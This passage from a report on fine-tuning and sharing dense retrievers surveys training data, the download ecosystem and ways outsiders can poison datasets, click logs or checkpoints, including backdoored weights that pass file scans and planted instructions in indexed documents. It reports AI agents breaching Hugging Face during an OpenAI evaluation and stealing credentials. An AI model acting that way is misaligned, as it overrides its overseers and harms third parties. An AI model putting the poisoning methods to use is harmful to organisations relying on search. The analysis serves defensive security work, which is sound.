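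Search logs cost almost nothing if people already search the collection. Each time someone clicks on a result for a query, the log records a possible positive. But clicks are weak evidence of relevance. People click on results near the top partly because of their position, and they can't click on documents that the old system never showed. A retriever trained on raw clicks will therefore repeat some of the old system's mistakes. Developers reduce this by counting only clicks that end the search, or by giving more weight to clicks further down the list. Publishers don't always explain how they use such data. On NVIDIA's card for Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, the answer to whether data from user interactions went into training is "yes", but none of the datasets listed is described that way.

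A new collection has neither experts' labels nor a log, but it always has documents, and a language model can write queries for them. The usual procedure is:

1. Split the documents into passages of the size that the retriever will search.
2. For each passage, ask a language model for one or more queries that it answers.
3. Remove queries that are too vague or that the passage doesn't answer.
4. Search the collection for each remaining query and take hard negatives from the results.
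5. Fine-tune the retriever, and test it on real queries.

In step 2, a language model given a passage from one insurance policy may write "What does the policy cover?", which fits every policy in the collection. *Arctic-Embed* (2024) addresses this by also showing the model passages that the query should not match, and reports that this was critical. It took the negatives from the real collection because they worked better than ones written by the model. On HotpotQA, training with the synthetic queries improved the retriever almost as much as training with the original human-written ones.

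*Gecko* (2024) addresses a different weakness, which is that another passage may answer a query more fully than the one it was generated from. After generating each query, *Gecko* retrieves the nearest passages, has the language model rank them, and chooses the positive and negatives from this ranking. This checks the positive as well as the negatives, which the filters in the previous section didn't do. But the same language model writes the queries and judges the answers, so the ranking may miss the model's own errors.

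The choice of language model for generating training data seems to matter little. Babakhin and colleagues generated 100,000 synthetic classification examples with each of six models and trained a separate retriever on each set. The retriever trained on data from the smallest model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 62.5 overall, almost the same as those trained on data from gpt-oss-120b and Llama-4-Maverick (both 62.4). An equal mix from all six models gave the best score, 62.9, compared with 62.0 without any synthetic classification data. Babakhin and colleagues think variety matters more than the quality of any one model.

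Small organisations might also worry about computing power, since in-batch negatives work best with large batches. Babakhin and colleagues left out in-batch negatives and used up to four hard negatives per query. This version of the loss had the best overall score when compared with three others on a one-billion-parameter model, and its retrieval score was within 0.6 points of the best. So an organisation with a single GPU may not lose much by doing the same, if its hard negatives are well chosen.

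### What adaptation gains, and what it costs

Babakhin and colleagues also compared synthetic data with real examples from the target task. They trained one model on about a million synthetic classification examples and another on the full training sets of five classification datasets, about 75,000 real examples in total. They scored both models on the datasets' test portions.

| Task | Real examples | Neither | Synthetic | Real |
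|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual statements in Amazon reviews | 17,700 | 73.1 | 82.6 | 90.5 |
| Czech product reviews | 24,000 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 71.7 |
| Greek legal code | 28,500 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 60.5 |
| Emotional tone in Estonian | 3,300 | 38.8 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| Topics of tweets | 1,500 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

Real examples worked better than synthetic ones on all five datasets, by the widest margin on Greek law, the most specialised. But the synthetic examples were general, not written from the target texts as in the procedure above, so the test probably understates what synthetic data can do for one collection. The paper notes that 1,500 tweets did more than a million synthetic examples. That comparison slightly overstates the effect of the tweets, because the same model had also been trained on the other four datasets.

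These tasks measure classification rather than search. The training is nearly the same, with the correct category's name as the positive and wrong categories as negatives, but choosing among a few categories is much easier than choosing among millions of passages. Gains in retrieval can be smaller, as in Clop and Teglia's clean fine-tuning on NFCorpus and HotpotQA. The later stages of training work well for code. LightOn's retriever, which was trained on code pairs only during fine-tuning, scored 71.5 on code MTEB, not far below Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's 75.4.

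Fine-tuning sometimes has almost no effect. Schechter Vera and colleagues took a model at the end of distillation and, for the same number of steps, either continued distilling it or fine-tuned it with the contrastive loss. In the finished model, this fine-tuning stage covers about 600 billion tokens.

| Task | Before | More distillation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 50.1 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
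| Video | 43.3 | 43.9 | 47.8 |
| Visual documents (PDFs, slides, charts) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |

Fine-tuning helped with images and video, but it raised the score on documents by a tenth of a point, no more than further distillation did. The student may have already learned from the teacher most of what a model of its size could learn about documents. An organisation whose retriever already handles its documents well might also gain little from fine-tuning, and would need to measure the effect to find out.

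Adaptation can also make a retriever worse at other things. An update that moves "consideration" towards contract law moves it for every query. The risk grows when the training set is small and the developer goes through it many times. Schechter Vera and colleagues saw some tasks get worse during fine-tuning because the model overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere. They reduced the damage by averaging the final checkpoint with a much earlier one from the same run. An organisation can try the same with the retriever it downloaded and its own adapted version:

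W = (1 − a) · W(original) + a · W(adapted)

The fraction a lies between 0 and 1, and 0.5 gives the plain average. A lower value keeps more of the general ability and less of the specialist gain. Mixing some general pairs into the training data is another way to preserve general ability. If the system searches only contracts, a loss on film trivia doesn't matter, but many company systems use the same retriever for contracts, emails and product manuals.

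If a language model wrote both the training queries and the test queries, the fine-tuned retriever may score well just because it has learned how that model phrases questions. A few hundred real queries that were not used in training give a more reliable measure of whether fine-tuning worked. The original retriever should be tested on the same queries, as should BM25, which takes little compute to run.

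### Training on usefulness

All the pairs so far depend on somebody, or some model, judging that a document is relevant. A RAG system offers another signal: whether the generator answered correctly after reading the document. The formula that Lewis and colleagues used to average the generator's predictions over passages already contains it. If y is the correct answer, the loss is

L = −log Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k passages z

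and its gradient with respect to the score of passage z is

∂L/∂s(z) = p(z | x) − r(z)

where r(z) is the passage's share of the whole sum, p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) ÷ Σ p(z′ | x) · p(y | x, z′). The temperature is 1 here. In ordinary contrastive training, a label would decide which score goes up. Here a score goes up if the passage makes the correct answer more likely than the retrieved passages do on average.

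Suppose the retriever gives three passages equal shares of 0.333, and the generator assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.60 after the first, 0.15 after the second and 0.05 after the third. Then r is 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, and the gradients are −0.42, +0.15 and +0.27. Training raises the first passage's score and lowers the other two, although nobody has labelled the passages.

This signal teaches the retriever almost nothing when the generator can already produce the answer without a passage. The answer's probability is then about the same whichever passage the generator is given, so r(z) roughly equals p(z | x). The signal also rewards passages that lead to the right answer for a bad reason.

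Search agents make a passage's usefulness harder to judge because they search several times before answering. To answer "In which city was the director of *Alien* born?", an agent may first search for the director's name and then for "Ridley Scott birthplace". The passage that supplies the name doesn't contain the answer, but the agent needs it for the second search. The agent also writes that second query itself, and a retriever trained on complete human questions has had few examples like it.

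Agentic-R (2026) adapts retrievers to this kind of search. According to *Backdoor in the Loop*, it trains on queries written by the agent and considers how useful they are for reaching the answer. The retriever's input is the user's original question, a separator and the agent's current query, so a query such as "birthplace" comes with the question that shows whose birthplace is meant. The developers released an adapted E5 checkpoint and their training data.

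The experiments in *Backdoor in the Loop* used that E5 checkpoint and a second dense retriever, Contriever, which first had one epoch (one complete pass) of clean fine-tuning on the Agentic-R data. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, the unattacked agent's F1 was 55.5 with E5 and 51.0 with Contriever. These scores don't show how much the adaptation helped, because both retrievers had already been adapted. The adaptation may need repeating when the operator replaces the agent, because a different agent will write different queries.

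## Who trains and adapts retrievers, and what they share

Two teams had already worked on the E5 checkpoint used in the *Backdoor in the Loop* experiments: Microsoft's researchers, who trained the original, and the developers of Agentic-R. The paper describes such reuse as common because training a retriever is expensive. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) say the same of developers who build coding tools in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. Neither paper gives a figure for how common the practice is.

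### The parties

Laboratories do the most expensive training. Alibaba's Qwen team, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA all publish the weights of general retrievers. Qwen's retrievers come in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Anyone can download these weights, but some licences restrict their use. Modal's *Top embedding models on the MTEB leaderboard* lists the licence of llama-embed-nemotron-8b as non-commercial, so a company can't use it in a product.

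Individuals, start-ups and universities take these checkpoints and publish altered versions. Some fine-tune the model for a language or a field, while others only repackage the file, for instance by quantising it (storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated users rose from 17% to 39%. These figures cover every kind of model, and much of the shift came from people adapting image generators.

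Other companies, including OpenAI and Cohere, sell embeddings as a hosted service. The customer sends text and gets back vectors, and the weights stay on the provider's machines. Fine-tuning the model itself is possible only if the provider offers it. A customer without that option can still train a matrix W on its own labelled pairs and apply it to each query vector:

s(q, d) = (W · E_q(q)) · E_d(d)

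If W starts as the identity matrix, the scores are unchanged at first. Training then adjusts them without altering the provider's model or the stored document vectors. For vectors of 768 numbers, W has 589,824 entries. W only transforms the query vector, so it can't recover a distinction that the encoder has lost.

Consultancies and cloud services fine-tune retrievers for clients. The client supplies documents, and perhaps search logs or labelled pairs, and receives either a checkpoint or access to a running model. A client with the checkpoint can test the retriever as much as it likes and have someone else retrain it later, while a client with only access depends on the contractor for both.

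Finally, in-house teams run retrievers over their own organisation's documents. They may use a downloaded checkpoint as it is or fine-tune it themselves. They have real queries and people who can judge the answers, both of which contractors have to ask for.

### How many people download retrievers

The most downloaded model on Hugging Face is a retriever, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which dates from 2021 and has only 22.7 million parameters. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, took a snapshot of the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 255.4 million downloads in 30 days, or 9.1% of the sample's total. Models for sentence similarity, feature extraction and text ranking, the three categories closest to retrieval, made up 28.4% of downloads, compared with 17.6% for text generation.

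The table adds counts from Hugging Face's own listings and from a user's collection there, Hugging Face's *Embedding*.

| Checkpoint | Downloads in 30 days | Count |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 255.4 million | Friedman, 9 July 2026 |
| paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 48 million | Hugging Face, 26 May 2026 |
| bge-m3 | 35.2 million | Hugging Face, 18 July 2026 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 14.8 million | Hugging Face, 18 July 2026 |
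| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 10.8 million | Hugging Face, 25 July 2026 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 4.7 million | Hugging Face, 18 July 2026 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 18,900 | Hugging Face, 25 July 2026 |

Small models that run on ordinary hardware dominate download counts, and some are much older than the models at the top of the leaderboards. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has about 13,000 times as many downloads as NV-Embed-v2, an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters.

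But download counts don't measure how many users a model has. As Friedman explains, Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, and automated programs make many of them. At 255.4 million downloads a month, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 averages about 100 requests a second. One company's test system might download the model hundreds of times a day, while another company might download it once and use it to answer millions of queries.

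Longpre and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting at most one download per user per day. In some analyses they also ignored downloads made more than a year after a model's release, because old models get many requests from software that never really uses them. The second rule would remove all current downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is probably too strict for a model that people still choose. With their corrections, they counted 2.2 billion downloads in just over five years, whereas Friedman's raw total for 3,000 models was 2.81 billion in a single month. Growth explains some of the difference, but the counting method must explain much of it.

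The two approaches give closer results for proportions. In Longpre and colleagues' data, models for text embedding and classification made up 22.9% of downloads in 2025, not far from Friedman's 28.4%, though the categories differ. The share in Longpre's data was about 75% before late 2022, when image and text generators took off.

The 200 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, 0.01% of the total, probably account for less than the 49.6% of all downloads that Hugging Face (2026) reports. Longpre and colleagues give exactly the same percentage for 2,875 models, which they selected by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. Hugging Face seems to have left out the weekly selection when describing the figure.

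### Used unchanged, or fine-tuned?

Hugging Face download counts don't show whether a checkpoint is used as it is or trained further, so they aren't a reliable measure of the share of organisations that fine-tune. They also exclude hosted services, whose weights never leave the provider, so they can't show how the market divides between hosted and downloaded retrievers.

Published models partly show who trains retrievers. Sentence Transformers is a popular open-source library for training and running them. According to *sentence transformers joins hf*, which announced the library's move to Hugging Face, the company's hub has over 16,000 public Sentence Transformers models, and more than a million people use them each month. Even if each model had a different publisher, only about 16 in every 1,000 monthly users would have published one.

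This ratio is a poor guide to how many people fine-tune. An organisation that trains a retriever on its contracts or patient records has good reasons to keep it private, and the count excludes private models. The 16,000 also include models that aren't dense retrievers, since rerankers and two other types of model share the library's tag, according to Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*. Some aren't fine-tuned versions either, because repackaged copies can carry the tag too. We can safely conclude only that thousands of adapted retrievers are public and an unknown number are private.

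### How models descend from one another

A developer who publishes an altered model on Hugging Face can name its parent model in the metadata. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these declarations to build family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. IBM's language model granite-3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were quantised copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children.

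Information gets lost when models are adapted from other models. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's model card, the page that describes the model, is on average about half as long as its parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that a program filled in at least part of the page. In 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the two models had different licences. The child's licence was usually less restrictive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms.

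The trees include only the parents that developers chose to declare. A person can download a model, fine-tune it and upload it under a new name without mentioning where it came from. For this reason, the OECD warns on its page *Hugging Face* that it can't rule out double counting in its own model counts. The study also covers every kind of model, so its percentages may not hold for retrievers.

Sentence Transformers made the most-downloaded retriever, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, by training a six-layer language model that one of its developers, Nils Reimers, had uploaded. An account named Xenova then converted the retriever to a format that runs in web browsers. KimtOS, a software product, hosts a copy of Xenova's version on its own servers. KimtOS's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* explains that the product should never fetch a model from a third party while running. This protects its users if Xenova's version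 later changes or disappears, but they still depend on the work of everyone earlier in the chain.

### The same datasets in many models

Teams also reuse each other's training data. LG's embedding model, like Qwen3-Embedding and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, was trained on MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one passage. Its developers say in the *LGAI-EMBEDDING-Preview Technical Report* (2025) that they followed the top models on the English MTEB leaderboard. Copying the leaders' data is a sensible way to compete on the same benchmark, and it keeps the same datasets in use.

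Many teams download the datasets in a bundle that somebody has already cleaned, formatted and supplied with hard negatives. The *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) lists three such bundles as its main sources, all from BAAI's BGE family of retrievers. Together, the bundles contain all three datasets. The many false negatives that Thakur and colleagues found were also in a BGE collection. The experiments in *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) used training data only from one of the three bundles used for QZhou, with a Chinese translation of MS MARCO in place of the original. Translating a passage doesn't change its label, so a wrongly labelled pair stays wrongly labelled.

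Finding hard negatives takes a model, and anyone who reuses the data also reuses that model's choices. When a dataset had no hard negatives, QZhou's developers generated 30% of them with a language model and retrieved the rest with stella-large-zh-v3-1792d, an existing Chinese retriever. They used the results it ranked 10th to 30th, which avoids the top of the list, where unlabelled correct answers are most likely.

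*UIBK-Embedding* (2026) describes a retriever trained with a more elaborate set of relevance judgements from earlier work. Its developers started with Sourty and colleagues' collection of 1.56 million queries from MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and five other sources, which included hard negatives and a cross-encoder's score for each. They used their own retriever to find five more candidates per query and scored them with the cross-encoder. They kept up to four per query that scored at least one logit below the positive, which added 3.59 million negatives. A logit is a model's raw score before conversion to a probability, and a score one logit lower means the odds of relevance are about 2.7 times lower.

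The rule compares each candidate's score with the positive's. If the labelled positive scores 6, a candidate at 5.5 is too close and gets dropped, while one at 4.5 becomes a negative. If the label is wrong and the supposed positive scores only −2, a genuine answer at 6 can't become a negative, which limits the damage. But the wrong passage remains the positive, and training still pulls the query towards it.

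A shared dataset influences some retrievers more than others. A copy of the model card for the most popular retriever, Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, lists 100,231 pairs from Natural Questions out of 1.17 billion in total, which is less than one in ten thousand. In a fine-tuning set of one or two million pairs, they would make up about 5 to 10 percent. When two retrievers share much of their training data, their agreement on a ranking is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because both may have learned it from the same labels.

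Tracing data like this depends on developers publishing lists of their training data, and fewer now do. Longpre and colleagues found that models whose training data was disclosed and available fell from 79.3% of downloads in the years up to 2022 to 39.8% in 2025.

### What the receiver checks

People choosing a retriever usually look at benchmark accuracy first. Sentence Transformers recommends the MTEB leaderboard for ideas about which model to use, but warns about model size. Providers of hosted embeddings also report MTEB scores, including OpenAI, Google and Cohere, according to CodeSOTA's *Text Embedding Benchmark*.

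People who repackage models run smaller tests. SmartTasks' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2-GGUF*, the card for a quantised copy, reports a perfect result on 12 built-in queries and an nDCG@10 of 0.65 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. These tests can show that quantising the model didn't break it. The card gives no safety scores, on the grounds that "those do not apply to an embedding model". That makes sense for tests of offensive or dangerous answers, since a retriever doesn't generate text, but it leaves open whether the retriever has been manipulated to favour certain documents.

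Licences are easy to check because they are normally on the model card. One package on Hugging Face bundles at least eight retrievers from different developers and lists each one's origin and licence in a table. Developers can also fix the exact version they depend on, as KitsuMate does in *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 ONNX*, so that later changes to the original don't reach their users unnoticed.

Security companies check the model files. Protect AI's *sentence-transformers / all-MiniLM-L6-v2* lists scans of each version of the model. Such scanners look mainly for code that would run when somebody loads the file, and weights that rank the wrong document first contain no such code. Endor Labs' *sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2* gives the model 7 out of 10 overall, based on scores for security (4), activity (9), popularity (8) and quality (8). One quality signal is whether bots contribute changes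 to the project, which concerns how the developers maintain it, not how well the model retrieves.

Few developers could read all their training pairs. At ten seconds each, checking one pair for every query in Sourty and colleagues' collection would take about 4,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. Checking the 1.17 billion pairs behind all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would take over 1,600 years at the same pace. Developers use automatic filters instead, mostly to find false negatives or to remove examples that resemble the benchmark's test questions. QZhou's developers removed such examples, which makes the benchmark score more trustworthy but doesn't check whether the remaining pairs are correct.

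The table lists the main hand-offs. For hosted services and contractors, it lists the checks each side can make, not how often they make them.

| Who gives what | Who receives it | Normal checks | Seldom checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset creators: questions with labelled passages | Teams that assemble data bundles | Licence, format, duplicates | Whether each labelled passage answers its question |
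| Bundle makers: pairs, hard negatives, relevance scores | Laboratories and other model developers | Overlap with test sets, likely false negatives | Individual positives, errors of the model that chose the negatives |
| Laboratories: general checkpoints | Publishers of adapted versions, in-house teams | Benchmark accuracy, licence, file safety | Individual training pairs, rankings on unusual queries |
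| Publishers: fine-tuned or repackaged checkpoints | Application developers | A small retrieval test, licence, file safety | Undeclared ancestors, data from earlier rounds of training |
| Hosted services: vectors | Customers | Benchmark accuracy, price, privacy terms | Weights and training pairs, which the customer can't see |
| Clients: documents, search logs, labelled pairs | Consultancies and cloud services | Format, confidentiality, amount of data | Individual pairs, especially those from clicks |
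| Consultancies and cloud services: a fine-tuned retriever | Clients | Accuracy on a sample of the client's queries | Pairs that the contractor added, origin of the starting checkpoint |

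## Where outsiders can alter the data or the weights

An outsider can tamper with a retriever through its training data or its finished weights. Altered data has no effect until someone trains on it, whereas an altered checkpoint takes effect as soon as an operator deploys it. The last column of the table applies only to an attacker who wants the retriever to return their own text, not to one who just wants to make the answers worse.

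| Route | Access the attacker needs | What the victim must then do | How the attacker's text gets into the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dataset | An account to publish a new one, or write access to an existing one | Download it and fine-tune on it | Separately |
| Web pages harvested as pairs | Control of some pages that the collector visits | Collect pairs from them, or use a dataset that includes them, and train | Separately, unless the corpus comes from the same pages |
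| Documents used to write synthetic queries | A way to add a document to the collection | Generate queries from it and fine-tune | It is already there, if the collection is the corpus |
| Click and feedback logs | An ordinary user's access to the search | Turn the clicks into pairs and fine-tune | Beforehand, and it must already appear in the results |
| Fine-tuning contractor | The client's data and the training process | Deploy the retriever, or send queries to it | Separately, unless the contractor also builds the index |
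| Checkpoint on a model hub | An account to publish a new one, or control of a name that people trust | Download the weights and deploy them | Separately |

### Shared datasets

Anyone with an account can publish a dataset on Hugging Face. The publisher writes every query, positive and negative, which gives an attacker close control over what a retriever learns from the dataset. The hard part is getting people to use it, because it competes with established datasets such as MS MARCO and Natural Questions.

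Specialist fields are more exposed because they have fewer datasets to choose from. A hospital team looking for cardiology questions with matching passages might find only one public set. If that set has 5,000 pairs, 50 bad ones make up 1% of the training data. In a collection of a billion pairs, the same 50 would make up 0.000005%.

An attacker who edits an established dataset does not need to attract users, but does need write access or a maintainer's approval. The attacker could steal a maintainer's credentials, or submit a change that the maintainer accepts without checking every pair. An attacker could also edit a bundle of datasets, which would affect the bundle's users even if the original datasets are clean. Teams that downloaded the data before the edit, or pinned an earlier version, would not receive the change.

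### Web pages harvested as training pairs

The first round of retriever training often uses pairs that nobody has checked, such as a forum question and its reply, and an attacker can write both. Earlier poisoning research mostly assumed that an outsider could reliably get altered content into large web datasets. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied ten image datasets and found two ways to insert altered content.

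Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because cost, privacy or copyright prevents the publisher from distributing the images. Each user downloads the images and may get something different from what the publisher saw. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls all the images listed under it. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

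Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a version of CLIP on the result. The attack made CLIP assign a chosen image to the wrong category in 60% of cases. CLIP is a useful comparison because it has an image encoder and a text encoder trained with a contrastive loss, much like a dense retriever. To check that people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought expired domains and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

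Their second method exploits Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which many datasets use instead of the live site. The snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. The edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. The researchers estimated from edit histories, without editing anything, that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They expected limits on editing and bans on users to keep a real attack well below these rates.

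Six of the ten datasets now include a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file does, and the most popular download tool can check it. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had none. The check also discards many harmless images, because websites resize and re-encode them. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Hashes also don't protect against a page that was already malicious when the publisher recorded it.

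The expired-domain attack applies less directly to retrievers, because developers usually share text pairs as finished files. The Wikipedia attack applies more directly to some of them. Karpukhin and colleagues, for example, used BM25 to select some of their positives from Wikipedia. An edited article that repeated the question's words and included the answer could have become the positive without anyone choosing it. Their retrieval corpus also came from Wikipedia, so a single edit could have supplied both the training example and the document to retrieve.

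Newer retrievers depend less on harvested pairs, but the synthetic queries for Qwen3-Embedding were generated from documents in Qwen3's training text, much of which presumably comes from the web. An attacker's page could therefore still enter the training data as a document.

### Documents used to write synthetic queries

An organisation that fine-tunes a retriever on its own documents usually generates the training queries from them. Anyone who can add documents to the collection can then influence the training data. Many people can do this, because a company's system may index customer emails, supplier manuals and pages that any employee can edit. Since the attacker's document is in the corpus from the start, the attacker needs access only once, whereas most other routes require it twice.

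The attacker doesn't write the queries, though. If the language model writes ordinary questions that the document answers, fine-tuning helps the retriever find that document as it does any other. The attacker gains only if the document becomes the positive for questions that another document answers better. For example, a false refund policy would probably lead the language model to write "How long do customers have to return a product?", and training would then pull that question towards the false policy. The attacker could also put instructions in the document about which queries to write, since Clop and Teglia found that some models follow instructions planted in retrieved text.

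Filters can make this harder. *Gecko*'s ranking step compares the positive passage with nearby passages, so the genuine refund policy could replace the false one. A filter that only checks whether the query matches its document would keep the false policy, because the two match. The false policy might rank well even without fine-tuning, so a fair test of this route would have to measure how much fine-tuning raises its rank.

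### Click and feedback logs

An attacker without access to any files can search the system as any user would and click on the result they want to promote, or rate it favourably. Anyone can do this on a public help site, but on an internal system the attacker needs their own employee account or a stolen one. If the operator later treats clicks as positives, the false clicks become training examples.

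False clicks can promote an attacker's document, for example from eighth place to first, only if it already ranks high enough for someone to see and click on it. If the operator uses highly ranked documents that nobody clicked as hard negatives, a few fake sessions can also turn the correct document into a negative for that query.

Rare queries are the easiest targets. If honest users click on the right document five times a month, ten false clicks on another document outnumber theirs. The attack is harder if the operator counts only one click per account for each query, or requires clicks from several departments before accepting a query-document pair. The false clicks have no effect on the retriever until the next round of fine-tuning.

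### Fine-tuning contractors

A contractor has more access than any other outsider. It sees the client's documents, may write or select the training pairs, and controls the weights until delivery. It may also know which queries the client will use in the acceptance test. An attack by the contractor then requires nothing from the client except deploying the model. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoored generators, lists providers of customised fine-tuning among the possible attackers. A provider that trains retrievers would have the same opportunity.

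A contractor that tampered with a client's retriever would risk losing its contracts and reputation. An employee may care less about either, and someone who breaks into the contractor's systems has neither at stake. Such an intruder could alter the retrievers of several clients at once.

The contractor may be able to use a document already in the client's collection instead of planting one. For example, the retriever would only have to rank a supplier's legitimate brochure first whenever someone asks about that type of product. Searching the collection for malicious text would then find nothing.

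### Checkpoints on a model hub

An attacker can also publish a compromised retriever and present it as an improvement on a popular one. Li and colleagues' study of coding tools centers on this case. The attacker downloads an open retriever, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result for developers to adopt. The attack also requires vulnerable code in the collection that the tool searches, but the attacker doesn't need access to the collection, because developers often fill such collections from GitHub and Stack Overflow, where anyone can post.

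In the main experiment, the planted code amounted to less than 0.05% of the collection, and some of it reached the top five results in 51.29% of cases. The attacker knew what the collection contained, but success was similar when the attacker had to work from a public dataset instead. These rates apply only after a developer has adopted the model, and the experiments don't measure how often that would happen.

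An attacker who takes over a model name already in use doesn't have to persuade anyone to download the model. Developers fetch models from Hugging Face by the owner's name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that anyone could register an owner's name after its account had been deleted, and upload a different model under the old address. If the original model had disappeared, software that used it would fail until the attacker uploaded a replacement, and those failures might alert someone. If the owner had first moved the model to another account, Hugging Face redirected requests to the new address, so the software kept working. Registering the old name broke the redirect, and the same requests then fetched the attacker's model.

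Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services offered models whose owners no longer existed on Hugging Face. The researchers registered the missing names and uploaded models containing code that gave them access to the machine running the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with missing owners and blocking them. The researchers warned in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained. They hid the names of the affected models, so it's unclear whether any were retrievers.

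An attacker who takes over a retriever this way also has to make the new query encoder work with the operator's index, which contains vectors from the old model. If the attacker's model maps texts to different vectors, searches return nonsense and the operator soon notices. The attacker can avoid this by starting from the original weights and changing only how the model encodes queries. An operator who sets up a new system has no old vectors, so the attacker could use any working retriever.

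An attacker who uses a stolen write token, a credential that lets a program upload files, is even harder to detect because the change appears under the real owner's account. Developers who load the latest version receive the change automatically. Fixing an exact version prevents this and also protects developers when somebody else takes over the name.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had acted inside Hugging Face's network during an evaluation. The breach raised the possibility that someone had altered stored models or datasets, which could have affected the many organisations that download retrievers from Hugging Face.

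Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications hosted on the site). It also says the company verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. That is a stronger assurance than the one given for the models, and the company didn't explain how it had checked the models. The statement about tampering covers only public material, whereas many organisations keep their adapted retrievers in private repositories. Hugging Face was still working out at the time whether the breach had affected partner or customer data.

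Hugging Face released a longer technical report on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post about the breach, reports that the company found no unauthorised changes to its code and no writes to its databases from the machines it examined. The official accounts therefore give no reason to think the agents altered any retriever, but they don't show that the company checked every stored file.

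The agents got into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets on the site and ran code on one of the company's machines. The agents then collected credentials and moved into other systems. Hugging Face closed both weaknesses, replaced the affected credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The attack happened before anyone trained on the dataset, so checking its labels wouldn't have prevented it.

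### Malicious code and malicious associations

The payloads in both the Hugging Face breach and Saraf and Balassiano's tests were code. Some model formats can contain code that runs when somebody loads the file, and an attacker can use it to steal data or take control of the machine. Security scanners look for such code. Developers can also use the safetensors format, which by design can't execute code, as Hive Security notes in its advice on Hugging Face models.

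An attacker can plant a malicious association in a retriever's weights without adding any code. The file contains only numbers, and the usual program loads them. When a query contains the trigger, the retriever computes a vector close to that of the attacker's document, using the same operations as for any other query. A scanner can recognise a command that opens a network connection, but no single number in a weight matrix is suspicious. Comparing the file with the original model doesn't show whether it was poisoned either, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes the numbers.

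A backdoored retriever saved as safetensors can pass a file scan, because the scan checks that the file is safe to open but doesn't test whether the retriever's rankings have been manipulated. Pinning the model version keeps the weights the same, including any backdoor already in them when the operator chose that version.

Malicious code can give the attacker control of the whole machine, including the index and the documents, but it leaves traces such as unexpected network traffic. A malicious association changes only how results are ranked for certain queries, and the system otherwise runs normally.

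### Poisoned retrievers in real use

None of these studies documents a poisoned retriever in real use. The researchers built every poisoned retriever they tested and planted the documents in their own collections. The survey by Xu and colleagues covers 135 works on RAG security up to April 2026, but these are research publications, so it can't show how often attacks happen.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on web datasets by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In one dataset they found a single match, a domain reseller that answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in the other, but checked only a sample of its domains with modified images. This is some evidence that nobody had used the expired-domain method on those datasets by 2022. The search didn't cover text pairs, and there seems to be no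 comparable search for poisoned retrievers.

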